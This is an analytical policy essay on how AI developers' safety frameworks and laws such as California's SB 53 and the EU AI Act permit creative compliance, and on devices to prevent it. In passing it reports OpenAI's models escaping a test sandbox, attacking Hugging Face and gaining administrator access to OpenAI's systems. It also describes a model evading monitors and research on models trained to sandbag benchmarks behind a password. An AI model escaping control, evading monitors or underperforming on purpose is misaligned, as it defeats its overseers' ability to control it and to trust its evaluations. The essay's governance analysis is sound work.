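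OpenAI has gone further since. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after limited use revealed kinds of failure that its tests had missed. In August, with only preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be Critical, OpenAI kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, on hold while it looked for more evidence that its models were aligned. By then it was under intense public scrutiny over Hugging Face, so the August delay is weaker evidence of how it behaves without such scrutiny. The July pause is better evidence because only insiders were using the model, although OpenAI later chose to publicize the pause.

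It matters whether a precaution would delay a release. OpenAI had spent months preparing its safeguards against misuse before it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and Anthropic had its stricter protections ready when it released Claude Opus 4, so both companies could apply them and still release the model. OpenAI's safeguards against misalignment were, by its own account, not ready, and it decided that the framework did not require them. One model is not enough to establish a pattern, but that decision is consistent with a company being willing to pay for safeguards but not to delay a release until they are ready.

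The prediction that developers will interpret ambiguous wording in their own favor after the need arises is about half right. None of the three companies seems to have published the interpretation that favored it before needing it. But OpenAI resolved one ambiguous question about GPT-5.3-Codex against itself and another in its own favor, and there is no count of all such decisions to show which is more common.

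Many of these decisions also depend more on facts than on the framework's wording. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher reports. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. A developer that gives in to this pressure does not need to reinterpret its framework, because a model declared to lack the capability never reaches the trigger. Outsiders learned of OpenAI's reading of "in conjunction with" because the company had to explain it in writing. They would have had much less to argue with if OpenAI had instead reported that GPT-5.3-Codex was not High.

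## How much room do AI laws leave for compliance on paper?

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes, but the developer chooses which document serves as that framework. Anthropic and OpenAI already had detailed safety frameworks when the law took effect. Each wrote a second document to satisfy the law and kept the first one voluntary.

### Two frameworks each

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 came into force. It covers cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI sabotage or loss of control over AI. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do in each area and describes Anthropic's approach to safeguards. Anthropic said the framework would be its compliance document, while its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and set out what the company thinks best practice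 should be, even where that "goes beyond or otherwise differs from" the law.

Suppose a model could help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon. The Responsible Scaling Policy, as it stood that December, required Anthropic to have a set of protections called ASL-3, which included filters on dangerous requests and stronger security. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not provide them in time. The model would also enter a higher tier under the compliance framework, but according to Gallagher, Anthropic attached no binding safeguards to the tiers.

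OpenAI's legal document followed on 28 May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a top tier for cyberattacks, Tier 3, that is almost identical to the Critical level in the company's voluntary Preparedness Framework. The consequences are different:

| | Preparedness Framework (voluntary) | Frontier Governance Framework (legal) |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the level | Critical | Tier 3 |
| Response | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard | Apply "appropriate" safeguards, and do not deploy the model while the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels |
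| Models covered | Includes models still in development | Models released to the public, and in some cases models used internally |

OpenAI kept the condition that triggers a halt but left out the requirement to halt. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February was about which safeguards a High rating required. The legal framework has a similar middle tier but lists no safeguards for it, so critics could not make the same complaint under that document.

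The companies have respectable reasons for keeping two documents. OpenAI calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law, and says it uses the legal document to apply the relevant parts to specific regulatory duties. The two documents can also define catastrophic risk differently, and the voluntary one does not depend on the computing-power thresholds in statutes. A company that wants to experiment with its safety policy may also not want every experiment to be a legal promise, since it could be penalized for breaking its own rules, as Chrysler was for departing from its own specifications.

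Gallagher objects that the detailed promises are not binding and the binding ones are "vague and discretionary". In Gallagher's view, Anthropic designed its compliance framework to be easy to meet, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it. This is awkward for Anthropic, which had praised SB 53 for ensuring that developers could not quietly abandon their commitments as models improved or competition intensified. The law can do that only for commitments that a developer puts in the binding document.

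The thin documents are harder to call creative compliance. California's legislators deliberately left most of the content to developers, so a developer that promises little is using freedom they gave it, much as plant breeders did when the EU excluded older breeding methods from its rules on genetically modified crops.

Both pairs of documents support the fifth prediction, that a binding text will be thinner than a voluntary one, but only on safeguards. The binding documents cover more subjects. OpenAI's includes manipulation of the public and loss of control, neither of which is a category in the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's includes nuclear weapons and cyberattacks, both of which the company dropped from the Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. This is probably because regulators influenced the list of risks while developers decided what to promise about each one.

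OpenAI's legal document is also exact about procedure. The company must review the framework at least once a year and decide every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. These promises are easy to check, but they commit OpenAI to very little when a model turns out to be dangerous. The public document is the framework itself in California but only a summary of the one OpenAI uses for the EU's Code of Practice, so European regulators may see more.

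A thin legal framework does less damage if the company still follows its detailed voluntary one. Three months after publishing its legal framework, OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical under the voluntary one and strengthened its safeguards before release.

### The missing risk tiers

In September 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI was not even following the thin document. Forlini reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without assigning any of them a risk tier. The group was most concerned about loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework does not assess it as a separate risk and OpenAI's models had recently escaped a test.

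OpenAI replied that it publishes its findings in system cards and that the legal framework explains how its existing practices fit the requirements of particular laws.

Forlini describes the framework as a promise to give each model a tier from one to three in four categories, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI actually promised less than that:

- It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable".
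- It has no tiers for manipulation, and it calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern AI self-improvement.
- No tier comes with its own safeguards.
- It undertakes to document the results of its risk assessments and to publish "details" of them when a model launches, but does not expressly promise to publish the tier.

The allegation is therefore weak for manipulation, because there was no tier to assign. For cyberattacks, OpenAI omitted the label but gave the public nearly the same information, since a model that is Critical under one framework will almost always be Tier 3 under the other.

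Loss of control is the difficult case for OpenAI. A model reaches Tier 2 for this risk if it performs long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and can reliably evade detection, including by people or programs that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has about 50 pages on the model's alignment and how well OpenAI can monitor it, including a section on evading monitors. With so much relevant evidence, OpenAI would struggle to argue that assigning a tier was impracticable. It could still argue that using an exploratory tier was not "appropriate". If that is enough, OpenAI never has to use these tiers, and it is hard to see why it put them in a legal document.

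OpenAI could have settled the matter with one sentence in each system card. Leaving it out saved almost no work, but it spared the company from stating a conclusion that outsiders could dispute. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is unlikely to worry OpenAI much, since Gallagher puts the company's value at $730 billion.

No public ruling has addressed the missing tiers. Fortune (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when the Midas Project made its earlier complaint in February. In late September, the office served OpenAI with a subpoena about the Hugging Face attack and was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

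In a November lawsuit under unfair competition and nuisance law, California asks a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI responded that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. The next day it published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which still groups its assessments of dangerous capabilities by the categories in the Preparedness Framework.

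### Changing the promise

A developer that finds a promise too expensive can withdraw it instead of reading it narrowly. Anthropic did this in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who write for the research organization GovAI, compare the old and new texts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The main changes were these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
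|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards are not ready | No commitment to pause |
| Protecting future models from theft by governments | A commitment by Anthropic | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | First threshold: a model that can do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic | Only threshold: a model that can compress two years of past AI progress into one |
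| Public reporting | System cards for new models | System cards, plus a Risk Report every three to six months that also covers some internal models |
| Future safety work | Broad standards for later models, mostly undefined | A public list of specific goals, which Anthropic describes as "no hard commitments" |
| Competitors with stronger safeguards | No commitment to match them | A significant effort to match them if the cost is similar |

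Anthropic kept the protections it already had in place. It gave up promises about models that it had not yet built.

The promise to pause had never been absolute. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. A footnote in the second version contained a much wider exception, which allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to cross one of the same thresholds without equivalent protection. Many readers still took the promise as binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. If Anthropic had used the footnote to release a dangerous model, it would have followed the letter of the policy but defeated what most people understood to be its purpose. Anthropic amended the policy instead, which at least made the change visible.

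According to Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, another reason for the change was the pressure to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Crossing a threshold could have forced Anthropic to slow down while its rivals kept building, so its employees had a reason to doubt any test result that suggested a model had crossed one. If crossing a threshold has milder consequences for the company, its staff can be more honest about whether a model has done so.

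Williams and Freund reach a similar conclusion after a negative first reaction. They consider three choices that Anthropic had:

1. It could keep the promise and actually pause, which in its view would leave the lead to less careful developers.
2. It could keep the promise and use the exception when the time came. It would then have a reason to argue that its model added little to the existing danger, even if that was untrue.
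3. It could drop the promise, explain why and offer more transparency.

They prefer the third, because they think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow. This argument is convincing if Anthropic was almost certain not to pause, and they already thought a pause was unlikely. But if there was even a one in five chance that the promise would stop a dangerous release, removing it was a loss. They also accept that an announced pause could have prompted governments to act, whereas a report admitting to unacceptable risk probably would not.

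Anthropic could have been honest about the pause and still made stronger promises elsewhere. Williams and Freund suggest that it could have committed to minimum staffing for its safety goals, or required the board to approve any model above a certain capability. They also point out that the new reports depend mostly on Anthropic's account of itself. Version 3.0 required an outside review of a report only when the model was extremely capable and Anthropic had removed a significant amount from the published text.

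The sixth prediction was that developers would amend their commitments rather than break them. Anthropic's change supports it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. Gallagher quotes Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who had already argued in July 2024 that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

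There is less evidence for the more specific prediction that a company will raise a limit just before releasing a model that would have exceeded it. The closest case is the threshold for automated AI research, where Anthropic removed the lower of two levels and kept the higher one. To tell whether this case fits the prediction, outsiders would need to know how close Anthropic's models were to the lower level in February 2026.

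OpenAI's handling of Astra counts against the prediction that developers will move a threshold so they can release a particular model. The company announced in August that it would rewrite the Preparedness Framework, but it applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra before releasing the model. xAI does not fit the prediction either, since it reportedly declared its coding model exempt from the 50% limit on lying and did not change the limit. Developers have often withdrawn burdensome promises, but there is no clear case yet of one moving a threshold for a specific model.

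The law does little to slow a developer's changes to its own framework. OpenAI's legal framework allows the company 30 days after a material update to publish the change and the reasons for it. A developer with the same rule could amend its framework on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and wait until 31 March to publish the amendment and its reasons. It is unclear whether a court would accept an amendment that nobody outside the company had seen when the model came out.

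### Ways around the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains many more definitions and exemptions than SB 53, so it gives advisers more wording to work with. It also gives firms a reason to use them. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. The heaviest fines reach €35 million or 7% of global revenue, which makes openly ignoring the Act unattractive. Their three kinds of avoision could work as follows:

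| What the firm tries to escape | Example | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The whole Act, by falling outside its scope | A firm has a person approve an AI system's advice, then argues that the system is not autonomous enough to count as AI | A hypothesis, based on a similar argument about American rules for medical devices |
| Some or all duties, through an exemption | A firm calls a model open source but restricts its license or withholds documentation | Researchers have observed the practice, but not that firms use it to escape the Act |
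| Heavier duties, by choosing a category | A firm sells a system to schools as a general-purpose model, because the Act treats systems intended for education as high-risk | Companies do offer general-purpose models for education, but their reasons may be commercial |

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there was little documented avoision of the Act when they wrote in 2025. Some of their hypotheses also face obvious objections. The Act's definition of an AI system includes "recommendations" among the outputs it lists, so a system that only advises a person probably still qualifies. The partial exemption for open-source general-purpose models excludes models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable and potentially dangerous ones, so the largest developers cannot use the exemption for their best models.

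Google made a similar argument about scope when it faced a claim under Illinois's biometric privacy statute. It argued that the statute did not apply because the processing took place on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case because people had taken and uploaded the photographs in Illinois.

Researchers have also trained language models to score badly on a benchmark unless the user supplies a password, something like the defeat devices in Volkswagen's cars. A developer could use this technique to make a model look too weak for the Act's stricter duties. The experiment isn't evidence that any company has done this, and a company that did would be hiding a breach of the Act rather than relying on its wording.

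### Staying under a computing threshold

The Act's threshold for systemic risk, 10^25 computing operations, is the number most likely to lead developers to work to rule. An AI developer plans how much computing to use before training begins, so it can aim for 9.9 × 10^24 operations as easily as a solar developer can aim for 49.9 MW.

A company might be able to stay under a training-compute threshold without giving up much performance. Yew and colleagues describe distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. Suppose a company trains a large model with 3 × 10^25 operations and keeps it in-house, then uses it to train a small model with another 5 × 10^24. If only the second figure counts, the model it sells is at half the threshold, though it may perform nearly as well as the large one. A company could also spread training across many separate devices and say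 it cannot measure the total.

Unlike a limit on a boiler's operating hours, a limit on computing power may not reduce harm, because computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer may have a good commercial reason to reach the same capability with less computing power, but the model is no less dangerous.

The leading developers are unlikely to stay under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, because they compete by training the most capable models they can and would usually have to give that up. Smaller companies just below the frontier have more to gain from staying under it. The EU can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities, regardless of how much computing it used, although this gives developers a reason to choose benchmarks that make a model look ordinary. California's threshold is harder to avoid by distillation because it applies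 to developers, so a company that has trained one model with 10^26 operations is still covered when it makes a smaller one.

Yew and colleagues have no AI equivalent of the 174 solar farms at 49.9 MW. Xufeng He's simulation in *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on whether precise rules encourage firms to settle near a limit. He studied what might happen if governments wrote rules that computers could apply. Each simulated market had 80 firms, which chose among seven strategies ranging from doing more than the law required to openly breaking it. The firms learned by trial and error which strategies were profitable and copied successful competitors. The legal limit began at 0.58 on a scale of risk, and a firm counted as near the limit if it complied by a margin of no more than 0.045.

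The simulation ran each set of rules 30 times, for 240 rounds each:

| Rules | Firms just inside the limit | Harm to consumers (index) |
|---|---|---|
| Vague and fixed | 36.7% | 0.175 |
| Precise and fixed | 41.1% | 0.202 |
| Precise and regularly updated | 40.9% | 0.194 |
| Precise, with protections against gaming | 38.0% | 0.177 |

In a market of 80 firms, precise rules moved three or four more firms close to the limit. Regular updates hardly changed this. The protections against gaming made some audits unpredictable and added a check on whether firms were causing harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. In matched runs, these protections reduced the share of firms near the limit by 3.2 percentage points compared with precise, fixed rules. Most of the reduction in harm came from the check for harm.

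These effects are modest and were partly built into the simulation. The costs and harms of each strategy were invented, and firms were designed to adjust faster and copy each other more when the rules were precise. In separate runs, making only the regulator's measurements more precise produced a share of 37.6%, compared with 41.3% with the other assumptions included. Most of the clustering therefore depended on how the firms were designed to respond. The results are better evidence that the mechanism could work than that real companies behave this way.

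The gap between what firms did and what the regulator saw may be more useful. Under precise rules, the share that appeared to be just inside the limit rose from 28.1% to 40.3%, while the true share rose by only 4.4 percentage points. If AI developers replaced words such as "adequate" with test scores, outsiders might see many more results close to the limit even if the developers' conduct barely changed.

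### A gap in SB 53

Sometimes a law doesn't apply even though nobody has tried to avoid it. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. KQED explains that the law requires reports of critical safety incidents only if they kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state agreed the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Days later, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents, which the law did not require them to report either.

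OpenAI does not seem to have arranged the test to fit the exclusion. It was measuring how well its models could hack, and it would have had the same reason to do so without SB 53. It also disclosed that its models were responsible for the attack, rather than using the exclusion to stay silent. Silence would have been risky, though, because Hugging Face had published an account of the attack on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's disclosure.

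In August OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It was the first major AI laboratory to call for changes to the law, which it had opposed before passage. A company trying to benefit from the exclusion of these models would be unlikely to ask legislators to remove it.

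But OpenAI's proposed wording would leave another gap, because it limited serious incidents to conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information. The California Department of Justice alleges that OpenAI's agents also gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems. That would not count as a serious incident, because no third party was involved. OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls, but a duty to prevent such incidents would not by itself require developers to look for them and tell the state.

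A developer could still use the exclusion for evaluations to avoid reporting what went wrong in risky internal work by describing that work as a safety test, much as Japan's whalers relied on an exemption for research. There is no sign that OpenAI did this, but the state would find it hard to detect because the developer would not have to file a report. The Department of Justice says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state obtained that figure through an investigation, not through SB 53's reporting rules.

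## Which anti-avoidance devices would work on AI developers' frameworks?

Legislators and regulators designed the anti-avoidance devices in tax and accounting for rules that one party writes and another has to follow. An AI developer writes the rules it follows, so it can defeat many of these devices by editing the text. Procedural devices, which control when a developer may announce how it interprets a rule or weaken a promise, transfer best. A broad power to override the wording would be harder to use, because outsiders seldom see the evidence they would need.

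### Stating the purpose

The ban on defeat devices was meant to ensure low emissions in normal use, and a court could check whether a car met that purpose. Developers usually state much broader purposes for their frameworks. If a framework exists to reduce severe risks from AI, a company can argue that almost any release serves that purpose, since a less careful rival might otherwise take the lead. Anthropic made a similar argument when it withdrew its promise to pause.

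A developer could avoid this by stating each safeguard's purpose in one sentence next to its trigger. OpenAI could have written in its cybersecurity table that the misalignment safeguards protect against any highly skilled model that acts against the company's intentions, whether or not it can work alone for long. Either that sentence or one limiting the safeguards to models that can work alone for long would have prevented most of the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex.

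The EU has come closest to a purpose clause for AI. In a recital, an introductory statement that guides interpretation, signatories of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) recognize that its commitments should be interpreted in light of their aim, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risks. They also accept, in the Code's objectives, that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act, so a provider that fits the Code's wording has a good argument but not a complete defense.

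The recital governs the Code, but each signatory still writes its own framework. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that the Code sometimes asks providers to justify their criteria but leaves them room to decide what counts as adequate. The AI Office, which enforces these duties within the European Commission, could cite the recital when it rejects a weak justification. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to check the facts as well as the wording, by demanding documents and running its own evaluations, and to request corrective measures.

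### A general anti-avoidance principle

Recital 22 of the AI Act mentions preventing one kind of "circumvention", in which a European company pays a firm abroad to run a high-risk AI system and send back the results. The Act therefore covers foreign providers if they intend their systems' output for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues report that some commentators see rules like this as an attempt to stop developers from relocating to avoid the Act, but argue that similar opportunities remain. A recital cannot create a duty by itself. The Act does let authorities fine a provider that misclassifies a high-risk system to escape its duties, but that provision does not cover general-purpose models.

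The EU had already adopted a broader rule in its Digital Markets Act of 2022, which forbids the largest online platforms from undermining effective compliance through any contractual, commercial or technical behavior. The AI Act has no equivalent for developers of general-purpose models.

California's rule against deception covers some of the same conduct. SB 53 prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. The penalty clause that Kodama and Chen quote sets the same maximum for these statements as for breaking the framework.

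This rule may partly close the gap between a company's binding document and its voluntary one. If OpenAI told the public that it was following its voluntary Preparedness Framework while secretly ignoring part of it, the statement could be unlawful even though the framework is not binding. But a developer that openly announces a convenient reading of its framework has not misled anyone, and SB 53 excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The rule therefore works better against concealment than against creative compliance, which firms are often willing to defend in public.

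A real anti-avoidance principle for frameworks would have to cover amendments too. Otherwise a company could raise a limit just before a release and comply fully with the new text. Australia's tax law offers a way to judge such a change without proving what anyone was thinking, because it lists objective matters for the court to consider. For an AI framework, these could include:

- how close the model was to the old limit
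- whether the company had seen the model's results before it proposed the change
- whether the change affected anything except that release
- whether the company had identified the fault in the old limit earlier

A judge would need internal test results and board papers to answer these questions, and only California's attorney general can sue for a breach of SB 53. The same principle would add very little to a voluntary framework that a developer applied to itself.

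### Models, deployments and splitting

Substance-over-form definitions transfer more easily, because a developer can write them into a framework now. International accounting standards cover the orphan subsidiary by asking who has power over a business instead of who appoints its directors. A framework could similarly define its main terms by what a system can do and whom it can affect:

| Term | Definition by form | Definition by substance |
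|---|---|---|
| Model | A release with its own name | Any combination of a trained model, tools and reasoning time that can do materially more than the last one the company fully tested |
| Deployment | Release to customers | Any use that can affect people or systems outside a sealed test, including use by the company's own staff |

The definition of a model in the right-hand column would have prevented Google from relying on the argument that Deep Think was running on an already tested model. The definition of deployment would prevent OpenAI from excusing the attack on Hugging Face as a test, because the test was evidently not sealed.

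SB 53 defines deployment more narrowly, as making a model available to a third party, except where the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could be tempted to describe early access for paying customers as evaluation. California legislators have proposed extending the law to some internal uses. AB 1, introduced on 7 December 2026, would require developers to assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model internally, according to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026).

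Another bill introduced that day, SB 27, shows why such definitions will matter more. It would limit the share of a company's computing power that goes to AI research and development (Mowshowitz, 2026, *RTFB*). A company near the limit would have a reason to describe research as product testing or customer support. The bill would need to define research by what the computing produces, and someone would have to check the records.

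Rules against splitting are probably the easiest of these devices to transfer. Suppose a framework requires new tests after a 10% improvement, and a developer releases five updates that each improve the model by 8%. The model is now about 47% better, but no update has triggered a test. The framework could prevent this by comparing each update with the last fully tested version. Anthropic did something similar in the second version of its policy, which called for a new assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements.

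Existing laws also add some pieces together. SB 53 combines a developer's revenue with that of its affiliates, and it counts the computing power used for later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The AI Act's recitals count computing used to generate artificial training data, so if a company uses a large model to generate data for a small one, that computing counts toward the small model's total. It is less clear whether the computing used to train the large model also counts. Because these rules apply to the total, nobody has to prove why a developer split its work, as with the Irish peat workings.

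### Reading doubtful wording against its author

In a 1954 British case, a motorist crashed a five-seat car with six people in it. His insurance excluded accidents while the car was carrying a "load" greater than it was built for. The insurer refused to pay, but the Court of Appeal held that the word could refer to a weight of goods and did not clearly include an extra passenger. Because the insurer had written the policy, the court resolved the doubt against it, and it had to pay.

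Under the principle of *contra proferentem*, courts read an ambiguous contract term against the party that wrote it, mainly where the other party could only accept the contract. They do this because the author could have been clearer and might otherwise benefit from being vague. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to an AI developer's framework, since the public cannot negotiate the text and the developer can clarify it at any time.

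American courts have faced an even closer problem with government agencies, which write regulations and then interpret them. For decades, judges usually accepted an agency's reading of its own ambiguous regulation. Critics objected that this rewarded agencies for writing vaguely and choosing the meaning later. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court kept the practice but limited it. The ambiguity must be genuine, and the reading must reflect the agency's considered judgment rather than a position it adopted for convenience in a lawsuit or to justify what it had already done.

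For AI developers, the principle would mean that if a commitment has two reasonable meanings, the stricter one applies until the developer publishes a clarification. A developer could add this rule to its legal framework, and SB 53 would then make it binding without new legislation.

The principle helps when words are ambiguous but does little when they are vague. "In conjunction with" had two fairly definite meanings, so an outsider could have applied the stricter one, but "appropriate safeguards" has no stricter meaning. A company that expected courts to read its text this way might therefore replace ambiguous promises with openly discretionary ones. It is also sometimes unclear which reading is stricter. For example, giving more outsiders access to a dangerous model may improve testing but increase the chance of theft.

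A court might hesitate to impose a penalty on this basis, because judges often resolve doubts about penal laws in the defendant's favor. They do so mainly to protect people from punishment under rules they could not have understood. A developer that wrote the disputed sentence has a weaker claim to that protection, but it still has some claim, because its drafters may have overlooked the problem. Requiring the developer to apply the safeguard, without fining it for an honest mistake, would largely address this concern.

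### Announcing a reading before using it

Britain has required promoters of certain tax schemes to report them to the tax authority since 2004, generally within days of offering them to clients. The authority gives each scheme a number, which its users put on their tax returns. To decide whether to report a scheme, promoters only have to check whether it has one of several *hallmarks*, such as an unusually high fee or a wish to keep the details from competitors. They do not have to admit that it is abusive. The reports allow the government to change the law while a scheme is still spreading.

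The hallmarks matter because few companies would volunteer that they were reading their own rules creatively. AI developers could similarly have to publish an explanation when:

- they decide that a safeguard does not apply to a model that meets the literal trigger
- they exempt a type of product, and the text contains no exemption
- they rely on an older model's tests for a product that performs much better
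- a result is so close to a limit that chance could explain which side it is on
- they change a test or its scoring after seeing the result

All three disputes over AI developers' readings of their frameworks would have met at least one of these conditions. OpenAI explained its reading of "in conjunction with", but only when it released the model. A useful scheme would require a company to publish its reading some time before relying on it, perhaps 30 days. This would occasionally delay a release. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning about it, so if it had published a doubtful reading on the day of the warning, it would have had to wait three more days.

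Martino Lena proposes something similar for the EU but covers more than doubtful wording. The AI Office would publish a list of the stages in a model's life at which developers make choices that science cannot settle. Developers would then record their decision at each stage and the principle behind it. In one of her examples, OpenAI counted Astra's refusals of dangerous tasks in an ability test as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks. This was a cautious choice to risk overestimating the model's abilities rather than underestimating them, but the system card presented it like any technical detail. With a common list, the Office could compare developers' choices and see which company regularly differed from the others.

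McBarnet noticed a weakness of disclosure in tax, where advisers can treat an official's failure to object as approval and build on it. A disclosure scheme for AI should therefore state that official silence about a reading is not approval. The state also could not amend the disputed text, as it can in tax, because the text belongs to the company. But it could publish its disagreement, which would make it difficult for the company to claim later that nobody had warned it.

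### Asking for a ruling

A developer that wants certainty might prefer to ask an official in advance. British accountants often did this informally. McBarnet found that tax officials were reluctant to rule on hypothetical or anonymous transactions but valued the questions because they revealed advisers' latest ideas.

California has nobody who can give AI developers such a ruling. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the attorney general brings lawsuits. The EU is better placed because the Code's signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code coherently, according to a European Commission page quoted by AI for Less Suffering. The taskforce could discuss common questions, but a group of signatories should not rule on what its own members have promised.

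Rulings also create new opportunities for avoidance, because each one describes an arrangement that an official has accepted. To limit this, an authority could rule only on a named model, after seeing the full test results, and let the ruling expire when the company makes a material change. It would also need to answer within weeks, since developers often release models only a month or two apart. Few regulators have enough technical staff to do that, so rulings would have to wait until they do.

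### Who would judge?

HMRC must consult the British anti-abuse panel before acting, and the taxpayer does not choose the panel's members. AI developers have usually chosen their outside reviewers and decided what to show them. Martino Lena reports that Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to its Mythos 5.1 model before release. A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive committed the company to embedding outside evaluators. Anthropic may have had good reasons for both decisions, but in each case it decided whether to give outsiders access.

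Reviewers may also depend on a developer for their tools. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. That does not mean METR was lenient, but a company can end a review by withdrawing help that the reviewer cannot afford to replace.

California has taken a first step towards independent assessment of AI developers. SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". These organizations may accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, but not payment that depends on the result (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must also consider whether the organizations are free from the companies' control. No developer has to hire one, and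 Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, describes it as voluntary.

An earlier version, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), would have given developers civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. Edelman and colleagues found that judges often accepted employers' policies without checking whether they worked, and this bill would have required similar deference. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit over harm but does not decide it.

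AB 1 would go further by having the state assign evaluators to work inside the largest developers. Developers would no longer choose their reviewer, and an outsider would have regular access to the facts. But evaluators who find dangerous capabilities may not be the best people to decide what a promise means. A small panel of engineers, safety researchers and lawyers could decide that from documents, using the evaluators' evidence. If most of the panel came from the leading developers, it would face the same criticism as the British panel, whose members came from the tax profession.

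### Notice before a promise weakens

SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish its revised framework and its reasons for the change. If the change weakened a commitment, the developer could instead be required to publish it 60 days before it took effect, and the old text would continue to apply to any model whose safety testing had already begun. Changes that strengthened a commitment could apply immediately. In an emergency, the developer could weaken a commitment at once if it published its reasons the same day.

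A two-month notice period would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause, but it would have given critics time to object while the promise was still in force. It would be more effective against a company that loosened a limit so that a particular model would pass. No company has clearly done that yet, and a notice rule is easier to adopt before a company badly wants to break it.

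A developer could add this notice requirement to its binding framework without new legislation. The requirement would also have to cover its own removal. Otherwise the company could delete it first and then weaken the safeguard without notice.

### An illustrative clause

Some of these devices fit into a short clause. The version below is an illustration, not tested legal drafting:

> (1) We apply these safeguards so that nobody, including our own staff, uses a model with a dangerous capability before protection against that capability is in place. (2) If a commitment has two reasonable meanings, the stricter one applies unless we published the other at least 30 days before relying on it. (3) Conduct that fits our wording still breaches this framework if an informed outsider would conclude that it defeats the purpose in clause 1. We do not choose the outsider, who must have relevant expertise,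 see all the evidence we have, and gain nothing from our decision. (4) If the outsider finds a breach, we publish the finding, and we apply the missing safeguard within 14 days or stop the use until we have done so.

The outsider's test is stricter than Britain's double reasonableness test, which protects a taxpayer if anyone could reasonably defend the arrangement. That protection makes sense for people who must follow rules they did not write, but a developer writes its own rules and can protect itself by writing them more clearly.

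Paragraph 2 would have decided the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The wording had two reasonable meanings, since a critic had found it unclear in April 2025, well before OpenAI needed to rely on either one. OpenAI had not published its preferred meaning in advance, so it would have had to apply the misalignment safeguards or avoid large-scale internal use of the model.

If OpenAI had published its reading in time, the clause would have settled much less. The outsider would have had to decide whether the model was autonomous enough to be dangerous without those safeguards. OpenAI had no robust test for this, the outside evidence was mixed, and the clause does not specify who bears the burden of proof. A developer could add that it must show the capability is absent, which would be safer but would sometimes delay a harmless model.

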